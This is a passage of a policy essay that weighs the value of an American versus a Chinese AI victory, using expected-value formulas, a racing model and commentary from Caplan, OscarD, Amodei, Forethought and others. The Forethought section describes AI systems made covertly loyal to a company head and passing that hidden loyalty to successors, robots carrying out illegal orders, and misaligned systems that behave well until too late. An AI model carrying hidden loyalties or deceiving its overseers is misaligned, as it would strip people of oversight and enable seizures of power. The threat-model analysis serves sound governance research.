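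The economist Bryan Caplan examined whether totalitarian regimes could last in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a preview on Econlib (2005), he asked whether past regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concluded that succession was the weak point, because future leaders see freer countries and lose faith, and a regime can't shield them from those countries without falling dangerously behind. He later wrote on Econlib (2010) that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power".

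Such regimes have ended or softened from within because of lost faith or because police refused orders. An AI system that kept enforcing a dead leader's instructions, together with police who can't refuse, would remove both weaknesses. If the regime ruled the whole world, no foreign army could end it either.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord classes a permanent dystopia of this kind as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, because humanity would survive but lose nearly all of its potential. On the scale used here, the value of such a future would be close to 0.

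A Chinese victory might not lead there, however. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and suppose that any other kind of Chinese victory is worth 0.9. Then:

*v* = 0.9 × (1 − *q*)

This falls below 0.625 when *q* is above about 31%. An adviser who starts from these values and recommends racing in the earlier illustration must think that, if China won, it would have at least about a 31% chance of imposing permanent totalitarian rule on the world.

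Published estimates are much lower, but they are for the chance that stable totalitarianism emerges at all, whereas *q* assumes that China has already won, which removes most of the obstacles. In a passage reprinted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gets a figure below 1% from what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

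The published figures are still a useful check. Someone who gives China a 20% chance of decisive victory and sets *q* at 50% implies a 10% chance of permanent world totalitarianism by this route alone. That is twice Caplan's figure for a thousand years and more than ten times the one from 80,000 Hours. She may have good reasons for a higher estimate, since neither figure was built around current AI.

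### The essay on a Chinese-led future

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) is the most systematic attempt at the comparison. OscarD, who works on AI governance and isn't American, wanted to find out whether supporting the United States was merely selfish.

In the essay, OscarD expects people under Chinese dominance to live fairly well on average, partly because superintelligent planners could avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that caused a huge famine. OscarD gives little weight to the persecution of minorities because the estimate adds up the welfare of trillions of future people. OscarD expects few of them to belong to today's minorities, partly because the party may forcibly assimilate those groups.

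A commenter called Arepo looked up World Happiness Report data on how people in different countries rate their own lives. China scored 5.9, close to South Korea's 6.0 and below Taiwan's 6.7. Income accounts for some of the differences, and pollsters don't interview people in camps. Still, if a Chinese victory only meant that everyone lived as most Chinese people do now, these scores would be hard to reconcile with a *v* near zero.

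OscarD is torn about liberty. A government that nobody could overthrow might tolerate more dissent, but authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when secure, and free speech is worth less if it can't change anything.

In the essay, most of the gap between a Chinese and a Western victory comes from moral progress. OscarD argues that most of the growth in concern for women, minorities and animals over recent centuries began in the West, and that liberal democracies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. If the best futures depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet, life under Chinese rule could be comfortable and still miss most of the value that was possible. OscarD blames the Communist Party rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal.

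This reasoning can produce a low *v* even if nobody suffers. Suppose an American victory had a 20% chance of leading to an excellent future and a Chinese victory had a 5% chance. If only excellent futures had much value, *v* would be about 0.25. Someone who mainly wanted everybody to be safe and comfortable could accept the same probabilities and put *v* at 0.9.

Moral progress is also the factor with the weakest evidence. When a commenter asked for a source for the claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, OscarD called the claim "vibes-based" and admitted having no particular expertise on China. Wei Dai pointed out that belief in eternal divine punishment, which OscarD presumably opposes, is also more common in the West. David Althaus replied with a survey of more than 1,000 people. In it, 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared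 with 10% to 14% of Americans, though he warned that online surveys are unreliable on such abstract questions.

Another commenter, titotal, objected that OscarD treats the party's current values as fixed, although China's leaders have changed their worldview several times in a century. OscarD replied that superintelligence could lock those values in. That may be true, but it makes the conclusion depend on lock-in at least as much as on anything specific to China. As Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested, much would then depend on how the few people in charge worked out what to do, and whether they wanted to become wiser.

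OscarD also expects a Chinese lead to make loss of control over AI more likely, partly because fewer people in China work on that danger. The United States is ahead now, so any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both sides rushing. An American lead could be longer, and a three-month safety pause is easier with a year's lead than with a month's. A centralised Chinese programme might reduce competition among China's own companies, but OscarD thinks this effect is fairly weak.

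In a comment on Tomás B.'s post, Erich Grunewald adds that Chinese censorship could hide early warnings from the world, as it hid information about the origins of COVID-19. Mitchell Porter cites a 2024 Concordia AI report that found Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. That number had grown substantially, so the difference between the two countries may be shrinking.

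OscarD finds the effect on war unclear. A country far behind might accept that it had lost, or it might become desperate.

Accidents and war affect the probability of catastrophe, which the formula already counts separately from *v*. An adviser who cites Chinese developers' carelessness both to lower *v* and to raise the chance of catastrophe under a Chinese lead has counted it twice. Without accidents and war, the essay's case for a low *v* is mostly about moral progress and lock-in.

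The essay concludes that an American lead is good, and it supports denying China computing power. In the comments, OscarD is fairly confident that the lead is good but "quite uncertain how large this effect is". That confidence may be enough to justify a policy with little downside, such as guarding model weights against theft, but justifying a race requires some idea of how large the difference is. Arepo argues that Chinese rule could well be worse for welfare than rule by most liberal democracies, but that raising global tensions to prevent it could do more harm than it avoided.

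### Whether a secure ruler would still repress

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten believes people carry their worries about today's politics into a future where those politics won't apply. He imagines a technological singularity, a burst of AI-driven progress that packs thousands of years of advances into a few, and asks whether Xi Jinping would still put people in camps. Alexander says Xi did so because he feared the Uyghurs would revolt, and that nobody can revolt against someone who controls a singularity.

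A ruler would also have so much wealth that he could let everybody live as they pleased while giving up almost nothing himself. Alexander thinks anyone who isn't an active sadist would do so, and that Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet this low standard. He doesn't think the choice between them is important enough to justify lowering humanity's chance of survival, which means he puts *v* close to 1.

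The best reply comes from Caplan's *The totalitarian threat*, according to which totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. Most of it served to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of the regime, so a ruler with that aim has no reason to stop once he is safe.

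Xinjiang is a partial test of the two explanations. The Chinese government says the region has had no terrorist attacks since 2017, yet it continues to press Uyghurs to become more Chinese in language and religion. This fits Caplan's explanation better than Alexander's, although officials may believe that only the pressure keeps the region quiet. Alexander's explanation better fits the rest of China, where the party mostly demands obedience and leaves people's private lives alone, as it did not under Mao.

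Alexander also leaves out the period before a ruler becomes invulnerable. During that period, the ruler would still have enemies to fear and powerful new tools to use against them, and anyone he killed would not benefit from his later generosity.

### Rule at home and ambition abroad

Amodei most fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship", but much of his evidence about the Chinese Communist Party concerns how it treats people in China. Critics object that autocratic governments are not always aggressive. Myanmar's generals have oppressed their country for decades without invading another, while the United States, a democracy, invaded Iraq in 2003. China has fought no major war since it attacked Vietnam in 1979, although it threatens Taiwan, presses its claims in the South China Sea and fought a deadly border clash with India in 2020.

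This record is only modestly reassuring, because China has never been strong enough to do as it liked. A decisive lead in AI would remove the risks that have helped restrain it.

Caplan's work supplies a motive for expansion, since a regime would be safer without free countries next door if they make its future leaders lose faith. But his dilemma applies to a regime that would fall behind if it cut itself off. A China with a decisive lead could isolate its future leaders and stay ahead, so the lead that made conquest possible would also remove one reason for it. Another Econlib post, on Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, argues that totalitarian regimes hold on to power by making their subjects afraid of vicious foreign enemies. A regime that rules this way needs some enemies to remain.

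Amodei thinks AI-enabled repression is worth preventing even if no country takes over the world. Several powers could balance one another while each used AI to repress its own population, and people without powerful AI of their own would find it very hard to overthrow their rulers. Such repression would be dreadful for the people living under it, but it could happen in China without a Chinese victory, and an American lead would not prevent it unless the United States used that lead to change how China is governed.

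Amodei seems to want something like this. He writes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses". If so, an American victory would spare Chinese citizens some repression, and their *v* should be lower than the 0.9 in the table. Chinese leaders fear that outcome, though, so they would have more reason to race.

### A party that wants brakes

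In May 2025, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders. Shih described a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who would probably oversee a large Chinese AI programme. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing what the brakes were. According to Shih, the party is very afraid that someone, perhaps one of its own members, will use AI to usurp its power. He expects the party to place people who can stop an AI system in government agencies and companies. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has someone who can pull the plug, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

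Some people who worry about rogue AI conclude that the Chinese Communist Party might be the safer custodian of AI because it is so obsessed with control. The party would probably see an AI that resisted instructions as a rival for power, while an American company might see it as a bug to fix in the next version. Joseph Chu, commenting on OscarD's essay, adds that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described meeting a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of AI takeover very seriously.

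When Patel asked what would make the team shut a model down, Shih's example was a different danger, a model producing material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, faster than censors could control it. Censors can see forbidden videos spreading, but a misaligned system might behave well until it was too late, and people trained to look for political offences might not recognise the signs. Anyone who did would have to report bad news to superiors, which can be risky. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who warned colleagues about a new virus at the end of 2019. Patel pointed out that after DeepSeek's success, the authorities encouraged Chinese companies to adopt its models, and the companies did so as fast as they could. Shih agreed that the party wants to develop AI and will spend heavily on it.

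Still, someone with the authority to switch off a dangerous system is useful even if the party hired that person to watch for something else. If Shih is right, catastrophe under a Chinese lead is somewhat less likely than OscarD assumes.

Shih's account also affects *v*. He said that even if developers trained a system they thought was pretty good, the party would still want a human to check everything. If the party keeps human checkers, it will keep employing people who might one day refuse an order, and the permanent autocracy that Amodei fears will be harder to build.

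### What would change the estimate

Some of the differences between a Chinese victory and an American one are based on what the Chinese Communist Party does now, while others are forecasts of what it would do with far more power.

| Difference | Basis | Evidence that would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher treatment of minorities and dissidents | Present conduct | Whether controls ease where the party faces little threat |
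| Surveillance exports | Present conduct | Whether Beijing uses them to control the governments that buy them |
| Permanent autocracy | Extrapolation | Whether the party lets AI enforce its rules without human checks |
| Domination of other countries | Extrapolation | How China treats Taiwan and countries that come to depend on its AI |
| Slower moral progress | Extrapolation | Whether new moral ideas spread in China despite censorship |

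The differences in present conduct are well documented, but on their own they don't support a very low *v*. If everyone lived as most Chinese people do today, the world would be much less free than if everyone lived as Americans do, but still vastly better than extinction. An adviser who sets *v* at 0.2 therefore has to rely on the forecasts. The party's conduct in Xinjiang is relevant to those forecasts because it shows how far the party will go when it feels threatened, but it doesn't show whether the party's rule could become permanent or spread across the world.

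The succession to Xi, who is 73, will be a useful test of titotal's doubt that the party's values will last. If the next leaders abandon some of his policies, as Deng Xiaoping abandoned many of Mao's, that doubt would look more justified and *q* should fall. If Xi or his successors use AI to screen officials for loyalty and bind future leaders to his programme, *q* should rise, even if Chinese models are still months behind American ones.

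## What one's own side's victory would amount to

On the scale used for *v*, an American victory is worth 1 no matter who is in charge afterwards. Most advocates of winning assume the same. In its better scenario for 2028, for example, Anthropic writes that "democracies set the rules and norms around AI". But particular people would control the systems, and at the moment those people are the executives of a few private companies. A president could take control from them by law, contract or pressure, and the executive branch might then use the systems before Congress agreed on any rules.

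It matters a great deal whether a government or a company holds the power. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Google, though only the president commands an army. In January 2026, Amodei ranked the groups he feared might misuse AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted that it was awkward for him to name AI companies. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they have the best models and could influence the opinions of hundreds of millions of users.

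Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that Amodei describes how terrible this power would be while helping to give it to a military under Trump's command. People who like Trump can still accept part of the objection, because a domestic victory would give power to whoever held office at the time, and voters might have chosen that person for unrelated reasons, such as a promise about petrol prices.

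### The coalition of democracies

One answer is for several democratic states to share the power. In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", a term from a then-forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply of chips, scaling up quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.

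The coalition would use its lead both to pressure other countries through military superiority and to reward those that supported its efforts to promote democracy with a share in the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else. They would give up competing with the democracies in return for receiving the benefits and not having to fight a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, though he expected it to be very difficult to achieve.

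In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that besides sharing chips and denying them to adversaries, coalition members would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks, harmonise their approval of new medicines, and cooperate if AI destroyed many jobs. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, but would otherwise keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit any country willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside.

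A coalition could put some limits on an American president who abused the technology. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, so allies could threaten to withhold the machines and the chips. But American firms control most of the world's AI computing power, and allies who rely on American protection would hesitate to make that threat. Amodei doesn't say how the members would make decisions or what they would do if the strongest of them broke the rules.

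Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a closed group can't see what happens in the countries it excludes and has little legitimacy there. He notes that developing countries appear once in Amodei's plan, as recipients of benefits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, included rivals. Its terms were unequal, since five countries could keep their nuclear weapons and the other members could have none, but the Soviet Union helped write them. Amodei would invite China to join a coalition whose rules other countries had already written.

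### How the offer looks from Beijing

Chinese leaders who accepted the 2024 bargain would have to stop competing in a technology that Amodei expects to determine military power, while their rivals kept it. They would give up their best means of resisting the democracies and then face a campaign that might remove the Communist Party from power. Amodei wants democracies to send uncensored information and AI services into autocracies in ways their governments can't block. He imagines giving everyone an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

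The 2026 version of Amodei's proposal includes a promise to respect sovereignty, but it requires members to reject AI-powered repression. China could join only if the Communist Party gave up much of the surveillance it now relies on. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, under which America would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, would require less of China. Chinese leaders would find Amodei's terms harder to accept because those terms would be better for Chinese citizens.

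Corr (2025), who supports the plan, describes it in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* as a way to change China's government. Beijing would get the benefits of AI only if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan, India and its neighbours in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and Chinese citizens could build a movement for democracy. Corr says this is possible if democracies secure a monopoly over the most powerful AI. Chinese officials could reasonably read this as an ultimatum.

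Western critics describe the strategy in similar terms. According to *The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". The Decoder's headline, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, uses the phrase that the *Global Times* applied to his September essay.

Amodei could answer that a regime facing certain defeat would be better off taking the deal, and that its people would gain enormously. But the deal becomes attractive to Beijing only once resistance is hopeless, and until then Chinese leaders who know the terms have a strong reason to avoid ever being in that position.

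### Winning abroad and losing at home

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. But the departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within ten months. If software had handled dismissals at the Justice Department, there would have been no resignations to cause that outcry.

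Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The paper, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what might happen when AI can replace the soldiers, officials and company staff who can limit a leader by refusing to cooperate. It considers systems far more capable than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers.

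In one coup scenario, a president insists that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. He wouldn't need to control every unit, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the rest of the army from intervening.

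The head of an AI company could act more secretly. Once AI systems did the company's research, he could tell them to make the next generation covertly loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty to the next, and the armed forces could eventually buy a system that had it. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult today, because deceptive models are fairly easy to detect and building one would take a lot of work by employees, who might notice the plot.

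A small group with exclusive access to the best models could use them to plan propaganda, find legal loopholes, prosecute opponents selectively and replace independent election officials with obedient software. It might not need robots or hidden loyalties to take power. Like the rulers of some oil states, a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on taxpayers and have less reason to keep them content.

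Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but the armed forces of mature democracies rarely even attempt one. That record depends on soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too, so it is weak evidence that the risk would be small with an army of machines.

Competition with China could make such a coup easier. Forethought expects armed forces to automate to keep up with their rivals, and expects less scrutiny in a crisis. If an American general wanted another year to check whom the robots would obey, colleagues could object that China's were ready now. Racing may therefore make an American victory more likely but less valuable, even if the winner never loses control of its AI.

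### One project or several

Some people want to merge the leading Western AI developers into a single project, like the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether this would help. Pooling everyone's chips could extend the lead over China, and the project would have no Western competitors to race. It might also be easier to protect from spies. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the models or blockading Taiwan. Forethought can't tell whether the United States would end up more likely to win.

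The effect of a single project on the distribution of power is clearer. The project would have no competitors that understood its systems and had a reason to expose its misconduct. It could also keep its best models from the public without losing customers to a rival. Because there is only one president, it would probably work more closely with him than any of several projects could. The government could impose checks and require the project to license its models, but it could also withdraw those rules later.

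Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against such concentration, concedes that many separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards. It therefore leaves open that a single project may still be the best option available.

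The original Manhattan Project shows how little elected officials may know about their own government's programme. Harry Truman had led a Senate investigation into military spending before becoming vice-president, but he learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Very few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. Roosevelt was elected, but voters and most of their representatives had no say in how he used the project.

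### How far the safeguards have got

Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home completely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, since Ukraine or Taiwan might need them. His main fear about them is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button".

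In June he also proposed that autonomous weapons be accountable to courts and legislatures, perhaps through a legal panel that could switch them off, and that police and soldiers never use fully autonomous weapons against Americans. He wanted anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Forethought would also divide command of military AI so that no one person could stage a coup, and have independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties.

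| Safeguard | Progress |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | Started at Anthropic in 2026, with voluntary support elsewhere |
| Several suppliers of military AI | The Pentagon signed contracts with four developers in 2025 |
| Human judgement over autonomous weapons | A Pentagon directive, which the executive can change |
| No government purchases of Americans' data for mass surveillance | The House passed a bill in 2024 but the Senate did not |
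| No fully autonomous weapons at home | Proposed by Amodei in June 2026 |
| Courts or a legal panel with an off switch | Proposed by Amodei in June 2026 |

The evaluators have made the most progress. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who have the kind of access employees have. He noted that the White House accord, a voluntary agreement Trump and six technology companies signed in September, advocates similar steps. He now wants a law requiring such evaluators. They could catch a chief executive building secretly loyal models, but would have no access to a president's use of AI within the government.

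Forethought has some hope that contracts could restrain a president, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. An early test went badly. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar protections. The government had not rewritten Anthropic's terms, but it had shown other suppliers that they might face similar penalties if they refused its demands.

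### Whether democracies correct themselves

Defenders of an American victory can reply that democracies correct their mistakes. Nixon had to resign, and in 1975 Congress investigated the intelligence agencies' spying on Americans. In 1978 it required court approval for much of their domestic wiretapping. Voters can also replace a president they regret. Even a flawed American victory might therefore leave more options open than a Chinese one, because a later government could share the power or give some of it up.

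The American atomic monopoly partly supports this reply, since Truman still had to face the voters in 1948, while it lasted. But advanced AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could be used to watch political opponents or police a city.

Elections might also come too late. Presidential elections are held every four years, so if a president could make a lead permanent within a year, voters would probably have no chance to replace him first. Courts and Congress can act sooner, but a court order has no effect unless somebody carries it out. Under Nixon, officials resigned, a senior FBI official talked to reporters, and the president obeyed the Supreme Court's order to hand over his tapes. AI could replace such officials, and a president whose AI systems obeyed only him could ignore the court.

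If AI progress became explosive, the first project to build AGI might be able to decide what happened to the rest of the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the project could choose to hand power back to political leaders or publish its models, but the choice would be its own. There would also be little outside pressure. If America dominated the world and then became a dictatorship, no freer country could keep up with it, so its future leaders would have no reason to lose faith in their system the way Caplan described.

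The self-correction argument is strongest when the American lead is modest, people still do most government work, and other countries remain powerful. It is weakest when the lead is decisive, but the case for racing depends on a decisive lead, since that is what would make a Chinese victory so terrible. Advocates of racing can still say that the United States would start with elections, independent courts and several competing AI companies, while China would start without elections or independent courts. That is a good reason to expect a better result from an American victory, but it doesn't make a good result certain.

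### What this does to the formula

Suppose a domestic victory is worth 1 only if it leaves democratic checks intact. Let *s* be the chance that somebody on the winning side seizes permanent power, and suppose that outcome is worth 0.2, the same as the first adviser gives a Chinese victory. The expected value of a domestic victory, *d*, is then:

*d* = 1 − 0.8*s*

In the earlier formula, the gain from extra domestic victories was *a* × 1. It is now *a* × *d*, so racing is better when:

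*v* < *d* × *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *s* is 25%, then *d* is 0.8, and the break-even value of *v* in the original illustration falls from 0.625 to 0.5. The first adviser, who sets *v* at 0.2, should still recommend racing, but the gain she expects falls from 0.17 to 0.12. An adviser who sets *v* at 0.55 should change his recommendation from racing to restraint.

This calculation assumes that a seizure of power is equally likely with or without a race. If racing leads to hasty military automation or a single national project, the chance should be higher after a race. If the chance is 10% under restraint, restraint becomes the better choice for the first adviser only when the chance after a race is above about 41%. For someone who sets *v* at 0.5, the threshold is about 16%.

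An adviser who wants to race therefore has a strong reason to want the safeguards in place first. If the safeguards cut the chance of a seizure after a race from 40% to 10%, they would add about 0.14 to the value of racing, nearly as much as the 0.17 the first adviser originally expected to gain by racing.

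## How racing adds danger for both sides

In the illustrative figures so far, racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 25%. The extra risk could come from developers who skip precautions in their hurry and lose control of what they have built, or from a losing side that attacks while it still can. Either way, the leading country would suffer along with its rival.

### A model of cutting corners

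*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety several competing teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

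The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, while another has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the weaker team wins by 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity is therefore 1 − *v*, so the adviser who set *v* at 0.2 has an enmity of 0.8, and the one who set it at 0.7 has 0.3.

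The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/µ. But with *n* equally matched teams it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

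*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table gives the chance of disaster for the two advisers' values of *v* when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *v* = 0.7 | 2 teams, *v* = 0.2 | 5 teams, *v* = 0.7 | 5 teams, *v* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 38% | 33% | 75% |
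| Only its own | 49% | 63% | 62% | 80% |
| Everybody's | 27% | 59% | 51% | 79% |

Greater enmity increases the danger in every row, so racing is most dangerous between rivals who dread each other's victory. These rivals are also the most likely to recommend racing.

Extra teams usually increase the danger too, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. A larger µ always makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more and teams gain less by skipping precautions.

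Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. This seems to count against spending heavily to find out how far China has got. But every team in the model is certain to be racing, so no team can discover that its rival isn't, as the Alsos mission discovered about Germany.

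When everybody's capability is known, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level up to that limit without being overtaken. A lead of 0.24 allows a safety level of up to 0.3 if enmity is 0.8, and up to 0.8 if enmity is 0.3.

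That calculation uses the follower's enmity, so how carefully American developers can work would depend on how much Chinese leaders dread an American victory. Amodei's offer to Beijing would require the Communist Party to give up much of its surveillance, which adds to that dread and so reduces how much care the American lead allows.

Nobody has measured µ for AI, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. It gives every team the same enmity, and the teams can't steal from one another, make agreements or attack. It also assumes precautions always slow a team down. In practice, an accident can force a careless developer to stop, as OpenAI found in 2026.

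### What hurry takes away

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe some of the things that the single number *s* leaves out. They count five catastrophic risks, each of which could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- a misaligned AI takes power
- whoever controls an obedient AI misuses it
- a state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI
- one disruption follows another until society can't recover
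- people gradually hand over power to systems that each do what their users ask.

Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the first of the five risks. If each risk independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%. Removing the first risk would lower that to about 19%.

Advocates of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing leaves researchers less time to study each model before a more powerful one replaces it. If racing doubled the speed of development, they would have half as long.

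They also argue that tests are useful only to a developer that can act on the results. In a simple picture they take from the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, a developer must keep its systems below the level of capability it can handle safely, and it uses tests to find out when it is about to exceed that level. A developer under too much competitive pressure to stop will exceed it anyway. Much safety research consists of tests, so this is a serious problem for anyone who expects that research to make a race safe.

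Some precautions can't be hurried, such as passing laws and calming a crisis through diplomacy. Racing developers also have reason to hide what they are doing, which makes it harder for the public to object.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman start from two beliefs that advocates of racing usually hold: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

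If the Chinese government believed that an American superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, it would have a strong reason to stop the project by force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this. First, the Chinese government might not realise how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race. Second, the United States might keep its project secret, but spies and satellites would probably notice the data centres, the electricity use and the missing researchers. Third, the Chinese government might think it could still win, but then the race would be very close and neither side would have time for safety.

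Better security would keep Chinese spies from stealing the research and ending America's lead, but it would also leave Chinese leaders with one less way to keep up and more reason to attack.

The same beliefs imply that losing control would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would threaten the country that built it if nobody could control it, and the very fast progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to develop new ways to control it. The few people in charge of the system would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans, so Katzke and Futerman think liberal democracy might not survive even if the system did everything its owners wanted.

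Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the argument doesn't apply to people who want a modest lead and doubt that it would become permanent. It also doesn't prove that racing is irrational. In one of their examples, an American government about to finish a superintelligence thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. They accept that such a government would go ahead.

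The example depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose the whole 20% is Chinese dominance, and every outcome other than dominance or disaster is worth 1. The adviser who sets *v* at 0.2 expects to lose 0.16 by holding back and 0.10 by going ahead, so she would build it. The adviser who sets *v* at 0.7 expects to lose 0.06 by holding back, so he would wait. Katzke and Futerman hope to avoid the choice, because they think each government would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

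### A race that both sides lose

Tegmark makes a stronger claim against Amodei's coalition of democracies. *The Hopium Wars* calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either finishes, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thinks this describes AGI because developers are closer to building it than to controlling it. If he is right, racing turns Chinese victories into catastrophes without producing any American victories, so no value of *v* above zero could justify racing.

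Whether racing is worth the risk depends largely on how likely people are to lose control of AI. One commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 5% to 25%, and the chance of lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50% to 75%. Someone who believed those figures and hated autocracy could reasonably gamble on racing. Tegmark thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time, and challenges companies to publish their plans if they have them. He argues that they have no good reason for secrecy, since a company that lost the race would still want the winner's AI to be under control.

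Tegmark wants every country to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as driving cars or discovering medicines. Regulators would approve them as they approve drugs and aircraft. A jet engine must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and AGI would have to wait until its makers could offer a similar guarantee. He expects governments to adopt such rules for their own benefit, without needing a treaty first.

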